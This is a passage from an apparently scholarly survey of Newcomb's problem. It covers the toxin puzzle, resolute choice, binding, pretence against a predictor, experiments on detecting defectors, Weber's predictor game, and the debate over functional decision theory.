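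The scanner need not be perfect. Wapner (2024) considers an imperfect lie detector and reports estimates that current methods are 70% to 80% accurate. If the scanner were right 75% of the time, both about people who have the intention and about people who don't, having the intention would still be worth $500,000. She would have a strong incentive to form it, and forming it would be just as hard.

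Newcomb's problem is easier than the toxin puzzle in that the chooser may use a lawyer and a deposit to bind herself. It is harder in that a sincere intention may not be enough. The billionaire pays for the intention itself, while the predictor fills the box according to what it expects her to do. If it foresees that she will abandon her intention to take one box, it leaves that box empty.

Philosophers disagree about why the intention to drink is impossible. Kavka's explanation is that intending an act requires a good reason to do it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) discusses a counterexample from Alfred Mele. In it, a curse makes Ted drink any toxin he meets, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also last unless he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted can intend to drink, and so collect the million, although he has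 no good reason to drink. Mele concludes that ordinary people cannot form the intention because they believe they will not even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller thinks the obstacle is their belief that they will have no motive that could explain their drinking.

All three explanations suggest that a follower of CDT will have trouble forming an intention to take one box if she expects to decide afresh when she sees the boxes. She expects to take both for the extra $1,000, so she has no reason to take one box, does not expect to try, and foresees no motive for doing it. Lasting intentions like Ted's would not help her, since $1,000 is a sufficient reason to abandon such an intention. But a bare resolution could work for someone who would rather lose $1,000 than break it. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, and calls them strange. They seem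 less strange when keeping the promise means losing a small sum of money rather than suffering a day of pain.

### Resolute choice

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, the best-known defenders of resolute choice, think that an ordinary person can rationally form the intention to drink. Resolute choice is the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was the best plan to adopt, even if one would now do better by abandoning it. According to Rudy-Hiller, Gauthier holds that someone who has formed the intention has a reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best course of action open to her. Gauthier assumes that intending to drink and then not drinking is not a feasible course.

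In Newcomb's problem, this means comparing complete plans. At R = 0.9, resolving to take one box and then taking it is worth $900,000, while planning to take both is worth $101,000. Resolving to take one box and then taking both would be even better if it could work, but Gauthier would exclude that plan.

The argument depends on this exclusion. If the resolution makes taking both boxes impossible, it is a binding commitment, which CDT already recommends making before the prediction. If the resolute chooser can still take both, she would gain $1,000 by doing so, and she needs some further reason to refuse. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises how Gauthier and McClennen connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. Michael Bratman holds that sticking to an intention is rational only if the agent would not later regret it. Someone who drinks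 the toxin probably would regret it. A one-boxer might too, since she will know that she could have had another $1,000.

Resolute choice has a practical advantage. An agent who sincerely believes that keeping resolutions is rational can expect to keep her resolution to take one box, which removes the obstacle to forming it. A good predictor would then probably give her the million. But this shows only that holding the belief before the prediction is profitable, and a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept that without thinking the belief is true.

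### Consistency over time

A follower of CDT can consistently pay on Monday to commit to one box, even though she would take both boxes on Wednesday if she were free to. She wants the same thing on both days, but on Monday she is deciding whether to influence the prediction, and on Wednesday she is deciding whether to take another $1,000.

Economists face similar cases, which they call problems of time-inconsistency. The best plan includes a later step that will no longer be the best one when the time comes. Weber traces the comparison with Newcomb's problem to Roman Frydman and colleagues in 1982 and John Broome in 1989, who connected it with Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 work on government policy. In Broome's example, a government decides whether to expand the money supply, and the effect depends on what the public expects:

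| Government's act | Public expected | Result | Counterpart in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | No expansion | More employment (best) | Both boxes, opaque box full |
| Do not expand | No expansion | No change (second) | One box, opaque box full |
| Expand | Expansion | Inflation (third) | Both boxes, opaque box empty |
| Do not expand | Expansion | Recession (worst) | One box, opaque box empty |

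Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding. The public can work this out, so it expects an expansion, and the result is inflation. A government that could bind itself not to expand would get the second-best result instead of the third-best. The comparison supports the CDT follower's view that her problem is that she has no way to commit herself. But it is imperfect, because a government makes such decisions repeatedly and can build a reputation, while the chooser faces the boxes once.

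*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains that two-boxers rely on the principle that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off. Ahmed's more serious charge is that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates this version.

One can see how this might happen by adding a compulsory bet. After choosing her boxes but before opening them, the chooser must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that it was right wins $1,000 or loses $9,000. A bet that it was wrong wins $3,000 or loses $7,000. The predictor's accuracy is 90%, and she starts out nearly certain that she will take both boxes, so she thinks the opaque box has about a 10% chance of being full. Two of her possible sequences are:

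| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take both, then bet that the predictor was right** | $992,000 | $2,000 |
| **Take one, then bet that the predictor was wrong** | $993,000 | $3,000 |

The lower sequence pays $1,000 more in both states, but a follower of CDT chooses the upper one. She knows that if she took one box, she would conclude that the predictor had expected it and then bet that the predictor was right. Because she will bet this way whether she takes one box or both, she does better to take both.

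This is a real disadvantage, and the difference between Monday and Wednesday does not explain it away, because both decisions come after the prediction and she would gain by binding herself even then. But she needs to bind her bet. If she can only commit in advance to taking one box, she will still bet that the predictor was right and expect to do worse. Ahmed's own example is a sequential problem called Newcomb insurance, which Neal thinks no predictor could produce by ordinary means.

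### Whether lacking the ability to bind oneself excuses a theory

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend CDT against cases in which it leads to predictable losses. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in a finite time. God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, and expulsion is worth −10.

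If Eve thinks taking one piece will not affect whether she takes the others, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to taking only the first ten, she would get about 0.999 and stay in Eden. A plan she could revise would be useless, because after the tenth piece she would have good reason to take the eleventh. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

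Meacham generalizes this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for people who can't bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He then shows that the principle helps EDT more than CDT in the argument about who ends up rich.

Suppose both boxes are transparent. After seeing the contents, followers of both theories take both boxes, and a good predictor will usually have left them only $1,000. They differ about when it is worth binding themselves to take one box:

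| When she can bind herself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor gathers its evidence | Bind | Bind |
| After the prediction, before she sees the contents | Do not bind | Bind |
| After she sees the contents | Do not bind | Do not bind |

In the second row, we assume that the predictor can foresee whether she will bind herself. Under EDT, binding is then good evidence that the million is there, but under CDT it comes too late to affect whether the million is there.

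Meacham also discusses a betting case in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor reveals whether the bettor will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose, and she expects to lose $7. But if she could commit to her bets before hearing the predictions, she would bet on the Yankees too.

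Under the Binding Principle, then, neither case counts against EDT. The case where the prediction was made before the chooser's birth still counts against CDT, because a chooser who follows CDT takes both boxes and expects only $1,000 even if she can bind herself. A two-boxer can answer, as Lewis did, that the million was never available to this chooser, but can't blame her result on a lack of willpower or of a lawyer to bind her.

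Meacham rejects the principle because being able to bind oneself adds options and so changes the decision problem. A theory's success in the new problem does not excuse its failure in the original. He accepts a weaker excuse, which is that a bad result does not count against a theory if every theory would produce it without binding. But some rules would keep Eve in Eden, including the rule of acting as one would have bound oneself to act.

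His objection seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a given result is a failure. Eve's loss comes from her own choices, since she would have stayed in Eden if she had stopped after any finite number of pieces. But someone who first hears of the boxes after the prediction would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken one box.

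## Appearing to be a one-boxer and taking both

Someone who can't commit to one box, or doesn't want to give up the $1,000, might try to deceive the predictor. She would behave like a one-boxer while it examines her and then take both boxes. If she succeeds, she gets $1,001,000, the highest payoff in the problem.

### How convincing a pretender has to be

Let t be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing from a sincere one-boxer, and f the probability that it expects one-boxing from a pretender. The expected payoffs are:

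Sincerity: t · M

Pretence: f · M + K

Pretending is better when:

t − f < K/M

With the usual sums of $1,000 (K) and $1,000,000 (M), a pretender does better than a sincere one-boxer only if her chance of a full box is less than 0.1 percentage points lower. If the effort of pretending is as bad for her as losing e dollars, this limit falls to (K − e)/M. The limit is 0.04 percentage points when e is $600, and when e is $1,000 or more, her chance of a full box must be higher than the sincere one-boxer's.

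| M | t | f | Sincerity | Pretence | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.8995 | $900,000 | $900,500 | Pretence, by $500 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.85 | $900,000 | $851,000 | Sincerity, by $49,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.85 | $9,000 | $9,500 | Pretence, by $500 |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.75 | $9,000 | $8,500 | Sincerity, by $500 |

With t at 0.9 and M at a million, pretending earns more on average than sincere one-boxing only if the predictor sees through fewer than one in 900 of the pretenders it would otherwise have trusted. If M is only ten times K, the threshold is fewer than one in nine. The inequality holds whatever the predictor's motives are, because it depends on the predictor only through t and f. It applies under both EDT and CDT to someone choosing between the two plans before the examination, provided that t and f measure what each plan would bring about.

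Sincerity may not be an option for a follower of CDT who cannot bind herself to one-boxing. Her alternative to pretending is to two-box openly, and even clumsy pretence can be better than that. If the predictor mistakes 10% of open two-boxers and 15% of pretenders for one-boxers, an open two-boxer receives $101,000 on average and a pretender $151,000.

### Whether a good predictor would be fooled

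Slezak (2005) argues in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that such plans are futile. He reads Burgess's advice to commit to one box first and take both later as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and objects that a reliable predictor would anticipate it. He compares the chooser to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night.

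This is right if the quoted accuracy applies to pretenders as a group. If the predictor is 95% accurate about them, f is 0.05 and pretending has an expected payoff of $51,000. But accuracy across all two-boxers doesn't determine f, since pretenders could be a small minority that the predictor always misjudges.

Slezak also argues, more radically, that the only relevant brain state is the decision itself, so the predictor can't be relying on an earlier state that the decision might differ from. That would make pretence impossible by definition. It would also exclude every predictor that works from ordinary evidence, which Slezak accepts because he thinks the problem is incoherent and has no right answer.

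### Gauthier's partly visible dispositions

A more realistic comparison is with people who try to judge each other's honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate is a little like the predictor, because her choice depends on what she thinks her partner will do.

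In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever she gains by it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise does what benefits her most. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes two opposing arguments that Gauthier considers for people whose dispositions are fully transparent. The first favours straightforward maximisers, because they can exploit anyone who cooperates. Gauthier rejects it because nobody would cooperate with someone they could see was ready to exploit them, and he endorses the second argument, which favours constraint.

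Real people are neither transparent nor opaque. Gauthier calls them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let x be the probability that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for her own kind and is exploited. Finally, let s be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. On a scale where exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0, let C be the value of mutual cooperation and N the value of no cooperation. The average payoffs are:

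Constrained: N + s · m · (C − N) − (1 − s) · x · N

Straightforward: N + s · x · (1 − N)

Constraint is better when:

m/x > (1 − N)/(C − N) + (1 − s) · N/[s · (C − N)]

If C is 2/3 and N is 1/3, the right side becomes 1 + 1/s. Successful recognition must then be more than three times as likely as exploitation when half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely when only a tenth is.

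Sincerity beats pretence far more easily in Newcomb's problem than in Gauthier's example. With f at 0.85, sincerity does better when t exceeds about 1.0012 times f. One reason is that cheating a partner in Gauthier's example adds 50% to the payoff from cooperating, while taking the transparent box adds only 0.1% to the million. Also, other people's pretence doesn't reduce a one-boxer's winnings, at least while the predictor's methods stay fixed.

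Gauthier's further claim, that it is rational to keep the agreement when the time comes, is much less secure. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review of Frank's theory of the emotions, calls the criticism of constrained maximisation devastating. As with resolute choice, the inequality establishes only when it is beneficial to have the disposition.

### Frank's signals that are hard to fake

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) uses blushing to explain how dispositions could become visible. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage when a job requires trust. In his model, people's tastes develop according to how well those tastes solve problems that require committing to a course of action that will later look unattractive.

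Frank developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Guilt, sympathy and anger make some profitable acts unpleasant, and they also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to control. In Newcomb's problem, someone who would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame at taking both boxes has no reason to take them, and if the predictor can tell that she would feel this shame, it will fill the opaque box. A pretender would have to produce the same signs without the feeling. Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, stresses that the argument depends on the signs being hard to fake, since people would stop relying on signs that anyone could copy.

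Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that making a signal harder for defectors to produce does not protect it permanently, because a mutation that let them produce it as easily as cooperators do would spread. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that deceivers and their targets might keep improving at the same pace, but that one side could also gain an advantage. Frank expects people to evolve more scrutiny where meeting a cheat does more harm, but by the same reasoning they should evolve more skill at deception where cheating brings greater gains.

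### How well strangers detect defectors

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can predict each other's choices. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the design. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Mutual cooperation paid each player $2 and mutual defection $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator nothing. Each player also predicted what both partners would do, which gave 198 predictions.

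| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted cooperation** | 130 | 31 | 81% |
| **Predicted defection** | 16 | 21 | 57% |

Overall, 76% of the predictions were right. Random guesses with the same mix of answers would have been right about 65% of the time. But someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74% of the time, so the hit rate is a poor measure of the players' skill.

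Players expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors. If these rates were t and f in Newcomb's problem, a sincere one-boxer would expect about $890,000 and a pretender about $597,000. Pretending would yield more only if M were less than about 3.4 times K. The comparison is rough, since some defectors may have made little effort to hide their plans, and a skilled pretender would do better than the average defector.

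Later results are weaker and less consistent. Sparks and colleagues ran three experiments and measured accuracy with an odds ratio. This is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator, divided by the odds that a player predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. Their first experiment, with 60 people in groups of three or four, gave 0.90. The second, with 84 people, gave 2.19, and the third, with 158, gave 4.00. Combining these with the 1993 experiment and two other replications, they estimated a ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

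If t is 0.9, a ratio of 2.19 puts f at about 0.80. When M is $1 million, that gap of nearly 10 percentage points is almost a hundred times what is needed for sincerity to be the better plan. When M is $10,000, the two plans are almost equal, with pretending ahead by about $45. So even mediocre judges of character could make pretending a bad plan in the original problem.

What these judges detect is less clear. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three, and announced the game only afterwards. The students then predicted each other's choices no better than chance. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to defection, such as crossing one's arms and touching one's face, did not predict it either. Perhaps people in the games announced beforehand were detecting lies about a plan rather than a stable disposition to cheat. That ability would still help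 a predictor judge pretenders, who must know about the boxes before they can pretend, but not someone who had not yet heard of them.

Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, suggest a different source of accuracy. They filmed students for a few seconds before a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked raters around the world to guess their choices. Raters who saw a video or a photograph did better than chance, but no better than raters who learned only the player's gender. Some of what looks like reading a face may therefore be knowledge about groups. Pretending to be a one-boxer would be useless against a predictor that used only such knowledge, just as signing a contract is useless against Neal's predictor.

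### When the predictor adjusts to pretence

So far t and f have been fixed, but a predictor that aims to be accurate will change its methods if pretence becomes common. Suppose everyone behaves like a one-boxer during the examination, with a share s of them sincere and the rest pretending. The predictor can tell only whether a person looks genuine. 90% of sincere people look genuine, and so do 85% of pretenders.

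If someone looks genuine, the predictor should expect one-boxing when 0.9 · s is greater than 0.85 · (1 − s), so when s is above about 49%. If someone looks false, it should still expect one-boxing when 0.1 · s is greater than 0.15 · (1 − s), so when s is above 60%. If it cares only about being right as often as possible, then:

| Share who are sincere | What the predictor does | Which plan pays more |
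|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | Fills every box | Pretence, by $1,000 |
| 49% to 60% | Fills the box only for people who look genuine | Sincerity, by $49,000 |
| Below 49% | Leaves every box empty | Taking both, by $1,000 |

If people can choose either plan and move towards the one that pays more, the share of sincere people settles near 60%, provided it starts above 49%. Some pretenders remain because they are too rare for the predictor to gain by acting on its suspicions. If the share starts below 49%, looking sincere stops helping, so sincere people get nothing and switch to taking both boxes. Soon everyone gets $1,000 and the predictor is always right.

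If pretenders learn to look exactly like sincere one-boxers, the middle row disappears. Pretending then pays $1,000 more than sincerity whatever the share of pretenders, so it spreads until the signal is useless and the predictor leaves every opaque box empty.

The collapse depends on the predictor trying to be right. If it kept filling the box for everyone who looked sincere, however often it was wrong, sincere one-boxers would still average $49,000 more than pretenders, as long as it filled the box for 90% of the sincere and 85% of the pretenders. People who were able to commit to one-boxing would then stop pretending.

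### Weber's game between the chooser and the predictor

Weber gives the predictor explicit payoffs and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In 1972, Bar-Hillel and Margalit had treated the predictor as a player trying to be right. Weber objects that they fixed the predictor's chance of success in advance, which generally conflicts with the equilibrium they propose. In his game, the predictor's accuracy results from the players' reasoning.

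The game has three steps:

1. The predictor puts M in the opaque box or leaves it empty, and says that the box will hold M if and only if the chooser takes it alone.
2. She chooses without seeing what the predictor did.
3. She believes that, with probability b, the predictor will see her choice and be able to change the contents. Otherwise they stay as they were.

The predictor loses a little if the final contents do not match its statement, and otherwise has nothing at stake. Both players know b.

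Weber solves the game backwards. If the predictor can change the contents at the last step, it fills the box for a one-boxer and empties it for a two-boxer. It also leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random, so the player gains nothing by randomising. Let X be what the predictor first put in the box. At the second step, taking one box is worth (1 − b) · X + b · M to the player, and taking both is worth (1 − b) · X + K. X cancels out, so she takes one box if b is at least K/M, or one in a thousand. The predictor knows b and can work this out, so at the first step it fills the box if b is at least K/M and leaves it empty otherwise.

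The prediction is therefore always correct, without a brain scan or a track record. A chooser who thinks later interference is sufficiently likely gets $1,000,000, and one who doesn't gets $1,000. But this does not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because b is the chooser's credence that her act affects the contents. In the usual problem b is zero, and Weber's chooser then takes both boxes.

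The result requires only that the predictor slightly prefer being right, but it has no preferences in Wolpert and Benford's games. Without that preference, it would have no reason to correct the box's contents at the last step, and the player would have no reason to expect it to. A predictor that mainly wanted to save money would leave the box empty at both steps, and she should then take both boxes whatever the value of b.

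Perfect prediction can fail if the chooser is risk-seeking, so that each extra dollar is worth more to her than the last. The threshold for b then depends on what she thinks is already in the box. With u(x) again for the value of x dollars, the thresholds are:

Box empty at first: u(K)/u(M)

Box full at first: [u(M + K) − u(M)]/[u(M + K) − u(K)]

Suppose she values money at the square of the amount. The first threshold is one in a million and the second is about one in 500. If b is one in a thousand, she takes one box if she expects it to be empty and both if she expects it to be full. So whichever prediction she expects, she has a reason to falsify it. The predictor could avoid errors by threatening never to fill the box, which would lead her to take both. But the threat is not credible, because if she took one box anyway, a predictor able to change the contents would rather fill it and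 be right.

For a risk-averse chooser, the thresholds are in the reverse order. When b lies between them, she takes one box if she expects it to be full and both if she expects it to be empty, so either prediction would be correct. Weber says that the equilibrium with the full box is the only one, but the one with the empty box seems to meet his conditions too.

When b is private, someone whose b is below one in a thousand would like the predictor to think it is higher, so that it fills the box before she takes both. Weber proposes filling everyone's box at first, asking each chooser whether her b is above that threshold, and threatening those who admit to a low b with a loss, such as an exploding box, if they then take both. If nobody's b is below one in 10,000, a threatened loss of $9 million is enough to deter them from taking both.

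As Weber writes it, though, people who report a high b and take both boxes risk only an empty box. Someone with a b of one in 2,000 could falsely report a high b, take both boxes and expect $1,000,500, which is $500 more than she would get by taking one. The scheme works if the penalty applies to everyone who takes both boxes, whatever they reported. Even then, a predictor that cares only about being right gains nothing by imposing the penalty, so the chooser has to believe that the predictor has committed to imposing it.

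## Choosing a policy, and predictors that simulate the chooser

Weber's predictor needs no brain scan because it can work through the chooser's reasoning. If a predictor does this well, its forecast and her choice come from the same reasoning, although neither causes the other. Some decision theorists think she should take this connection into account even after the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty. In their view, she should make whichever choice would be the best result for her reasoning to produce, given that the predictor has modelled that reasoning.

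### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains the connection with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but has not worked out the product, which she knows is either 669,186 or 669,168. She should think the two answers equally likely, yet be almost certain that both screens will show the same one. No signal could pass between the calculators in time, and knowing their complete physical state doesn't remove the correlation, because she is unsure about the arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds the product to his causal diagram as an unobserved factor behind both displays.

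He treats decisions in the same way. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., gives the copy the choice, and fills the box if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Because he and the copy run the same computation, under timeless decision theory he should choose as if he were determining that computation's result, so he should take one box.

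A follower of CDT in Andy's place would compare taking one box with taking both while keeping the copy's choice fixed. Yudkowsky objects that this means imagining two different results from one computation. A causal theorist can reply that she doesn't expect the results to differ. She keeps the copy's choice fixed, as she would any other past event, to measure what her own act adds.

### Functional decision theory with an imperfect predictor

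Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, extend the idea to predictors that model the chooser less exactly. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule that one should choose whichever output of one's decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In notation close to the earlier formulas:

F(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | do(output = A)) · D(Oᵢ)

Here "do(output = A)" means that the chooser sets the output of her procedure to A in her model of the world, updates everything that depends on that output, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT can use the same formula, except that the chooser sets only her physical act.

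With a predictor that models her reasoning and is right 99% of the time, she would reason as follows:

1. Suppose my procedure's output is "one box". I will then take one box, and the predictor's model of me will do the same unless the predictor has made a mistake.
2. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99, so this output is worth $990,000.
3. Suppose the output is "both boxes". The opaque box is then full with probability 0.01, so this output is worth $11,000.
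4. My procedure should therefore output "one box".

EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories can disagree when some of the predictor's accuracy comes from another source. Suppose that with probability m the predictor models the chooser's reasoning correctly. Otherwise it goes by her birthplace and fills the box with probability b. Under FDT, the probability that the box is full is:

If the output is one box: m + (1 − m) · b

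If the output is both boxes: (1 − m) · b

The difference is m, so FDT recommends one box when m is greater than K/M, which is one in a thousand. FDT's calculation does not include accuracy that comes from the chooser's birthplace, but EDT's includes it as long as her decision is evidence about what the predictor inferred from her birthplace.

### When the predictor relies on a mere correlate

Yudkowsky's example of a mere correlate is a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Gum actually protects against the abscesses:

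| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the gene** | 89% die | 99% die |
| **Lacks the gene** | 8% die | 11% die |

Like the smoking lesion, the gene contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so FDT recommends chewing. Yudkowsky argues that this case differs from Newcomb's problem because a follower of CDT would commit to taking one box before the prediction but would never commit to avoiding gum. A two-boxer can accept this difference and say that it concerns only what she can influence before the prediction.

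In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes here, as it does with Neal's predictor, which sorts people into groups. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the original appeal of one-boxing did not depend on how the predictor worked.

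The researcher Abram Demski, whose replies appear below the essay, is not sure that one-boxing is desirable when the predictor's methods are so crude. He also suggests that a Scot who imagines choosing differently might have to imagine some other Scots choosing differently too, if they all reason the way they do because they read the same fairy tale as children. This would help only if enough people chose differently to change the prediction.

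Defenders of FDT seem more consistent if they accept two-boxing in these cases, but this weakens the argument from riches. One-boxers still get far richer on average with Neal's predictor, so a follower of FDT who takes both boxes must say, as Lewis did, that the one-boxers' wealth is no reason to copy them.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent boxes

FDT differs from both older theories in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

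Once she is in the city, paying only makes her poorer, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. If she foresees this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Under FDT, she supposes in turn that her procedure outputs "pay" and "refuse". If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of people, the expected losses are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

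Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

FDT therefore recommends paying, even after she has arrived. Unlike the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle, she can easily form the intention to pay, because she expects to have a reason to carry it out.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. In the version from Gary Drescher that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor puts M in the second box only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that evaluates whole policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. At 99% accuracy, the main policies are worth:

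| Policy | Chance that she sees the million | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box if the million is there, both if it is not** | 99% | $990,010 |
| **Always take both** | 1% | $11,000 |

So FDT, unlike EDT and CDT, recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. An FDT agent uses what she sees to determine which part of her policy to apply, but she still evaluates that policy using the probabilities from before she looked.

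Followers of EDT and CDT could do as well by committing themselves early enough, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of FDT doesn't need to, because she already acts as she would have committed herself to act. As with resolute choice, the question is whether this makes it rational to leave the $1,000.

### Objections from known outcomes

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory's advice "insane" in a blackmail case. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid blackmail.

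In MacAskill's higher-stakes version, a predictor has simulated someone choosing between two open boxes, Left and Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. It is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She can see a bomb in Left, and the predictor has written her a note explaining that it expected her to take Right. FDT recommends taking Left, which will burn her to death. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory: someone who knows exactly what the outcome of each act will be should choose the act with the better one.

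Demski replies that one should judge a policy by its expected value before the observation. A policy of taking Right is certain to cost $100, while a policy of taking Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a terrible death. The second policy is better unless that death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a good bet after losing it.

The comparison works for the policy, but the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet. Demski's calculation explains why one would want to be someone who takes Left, and MacAskill can agree with that. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so a person may have the best disposition and still act wrongly by following it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 essay named after the forum where many defenders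 of FDT write, describes the debate as an impasse and treats theories like FDT as accounts of commitment.

Counting winnings doesn't settle the matter either. Schwarz notes that followers of CDT do better once the blackmail has begun or the million is visible, but followers of FDT may do better over a lifetime because they face such situations less often or on better terms. A commenter answers that with perfect predictors, the situations in which FDT does worse could never arise. Schwarz replies that his predictors are fallible. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often have higher average winnings, but doubts that average winnings are the right test.

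He also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make people worse off over their whole lives. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, although his decision can't affect whether he was born. A follower of CDT would have no children and be happier.

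Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. They count Newcomb's predictor as fair because it rewards people for what they will choose, not for how they reach the choice. A predictor that rewarded everyone who decided by alphabetical order, whatever they chose, would be unfair. Schwarz doubts that FDT does best under any neutral definition of fairness, since a causal theorist can say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on something outside the chooser's control.

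### Where modelling ends and correlation begins

It is also hard to work out what would follow if the chooser's procedure gave a different output. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", then "it outputs two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like a wrong answer to 678 × 987. In standard logic, anything follows from such a falsehood. Schwarz says that on this supposition the opaque box would be empty, hold a million, and hold a round square.

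Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they lack a satisfactory account of these suppositions, but point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Schwarz suggests that the chooser instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. That would remove the contradiction, but she would still have to decide which predictions to change along with her choice.

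MacAskill argues that there is no clear line between a predictor that models her and a process that merely correlates with her choice. One could start with something like the gum gene and gradually make it more complex until it became a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

Demski answers that every theory based on expected value switches its advice somewhere. This answer works if modelling comes in degrees. In the mixed case above, the expected value of one-boxing under FDT exceeds that of two-boxing by m · M − K. This difference shrinks smoothly to zero as m falls to one in a thousand, so the advice switches only where the two choices are equally good.

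But this assumes that there is a fact about how much of the prediction comes from modelling, and MacAskill also doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different functions if it means the same in both countries. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right, and that the same is true of a chooser and a predictor's model of her.

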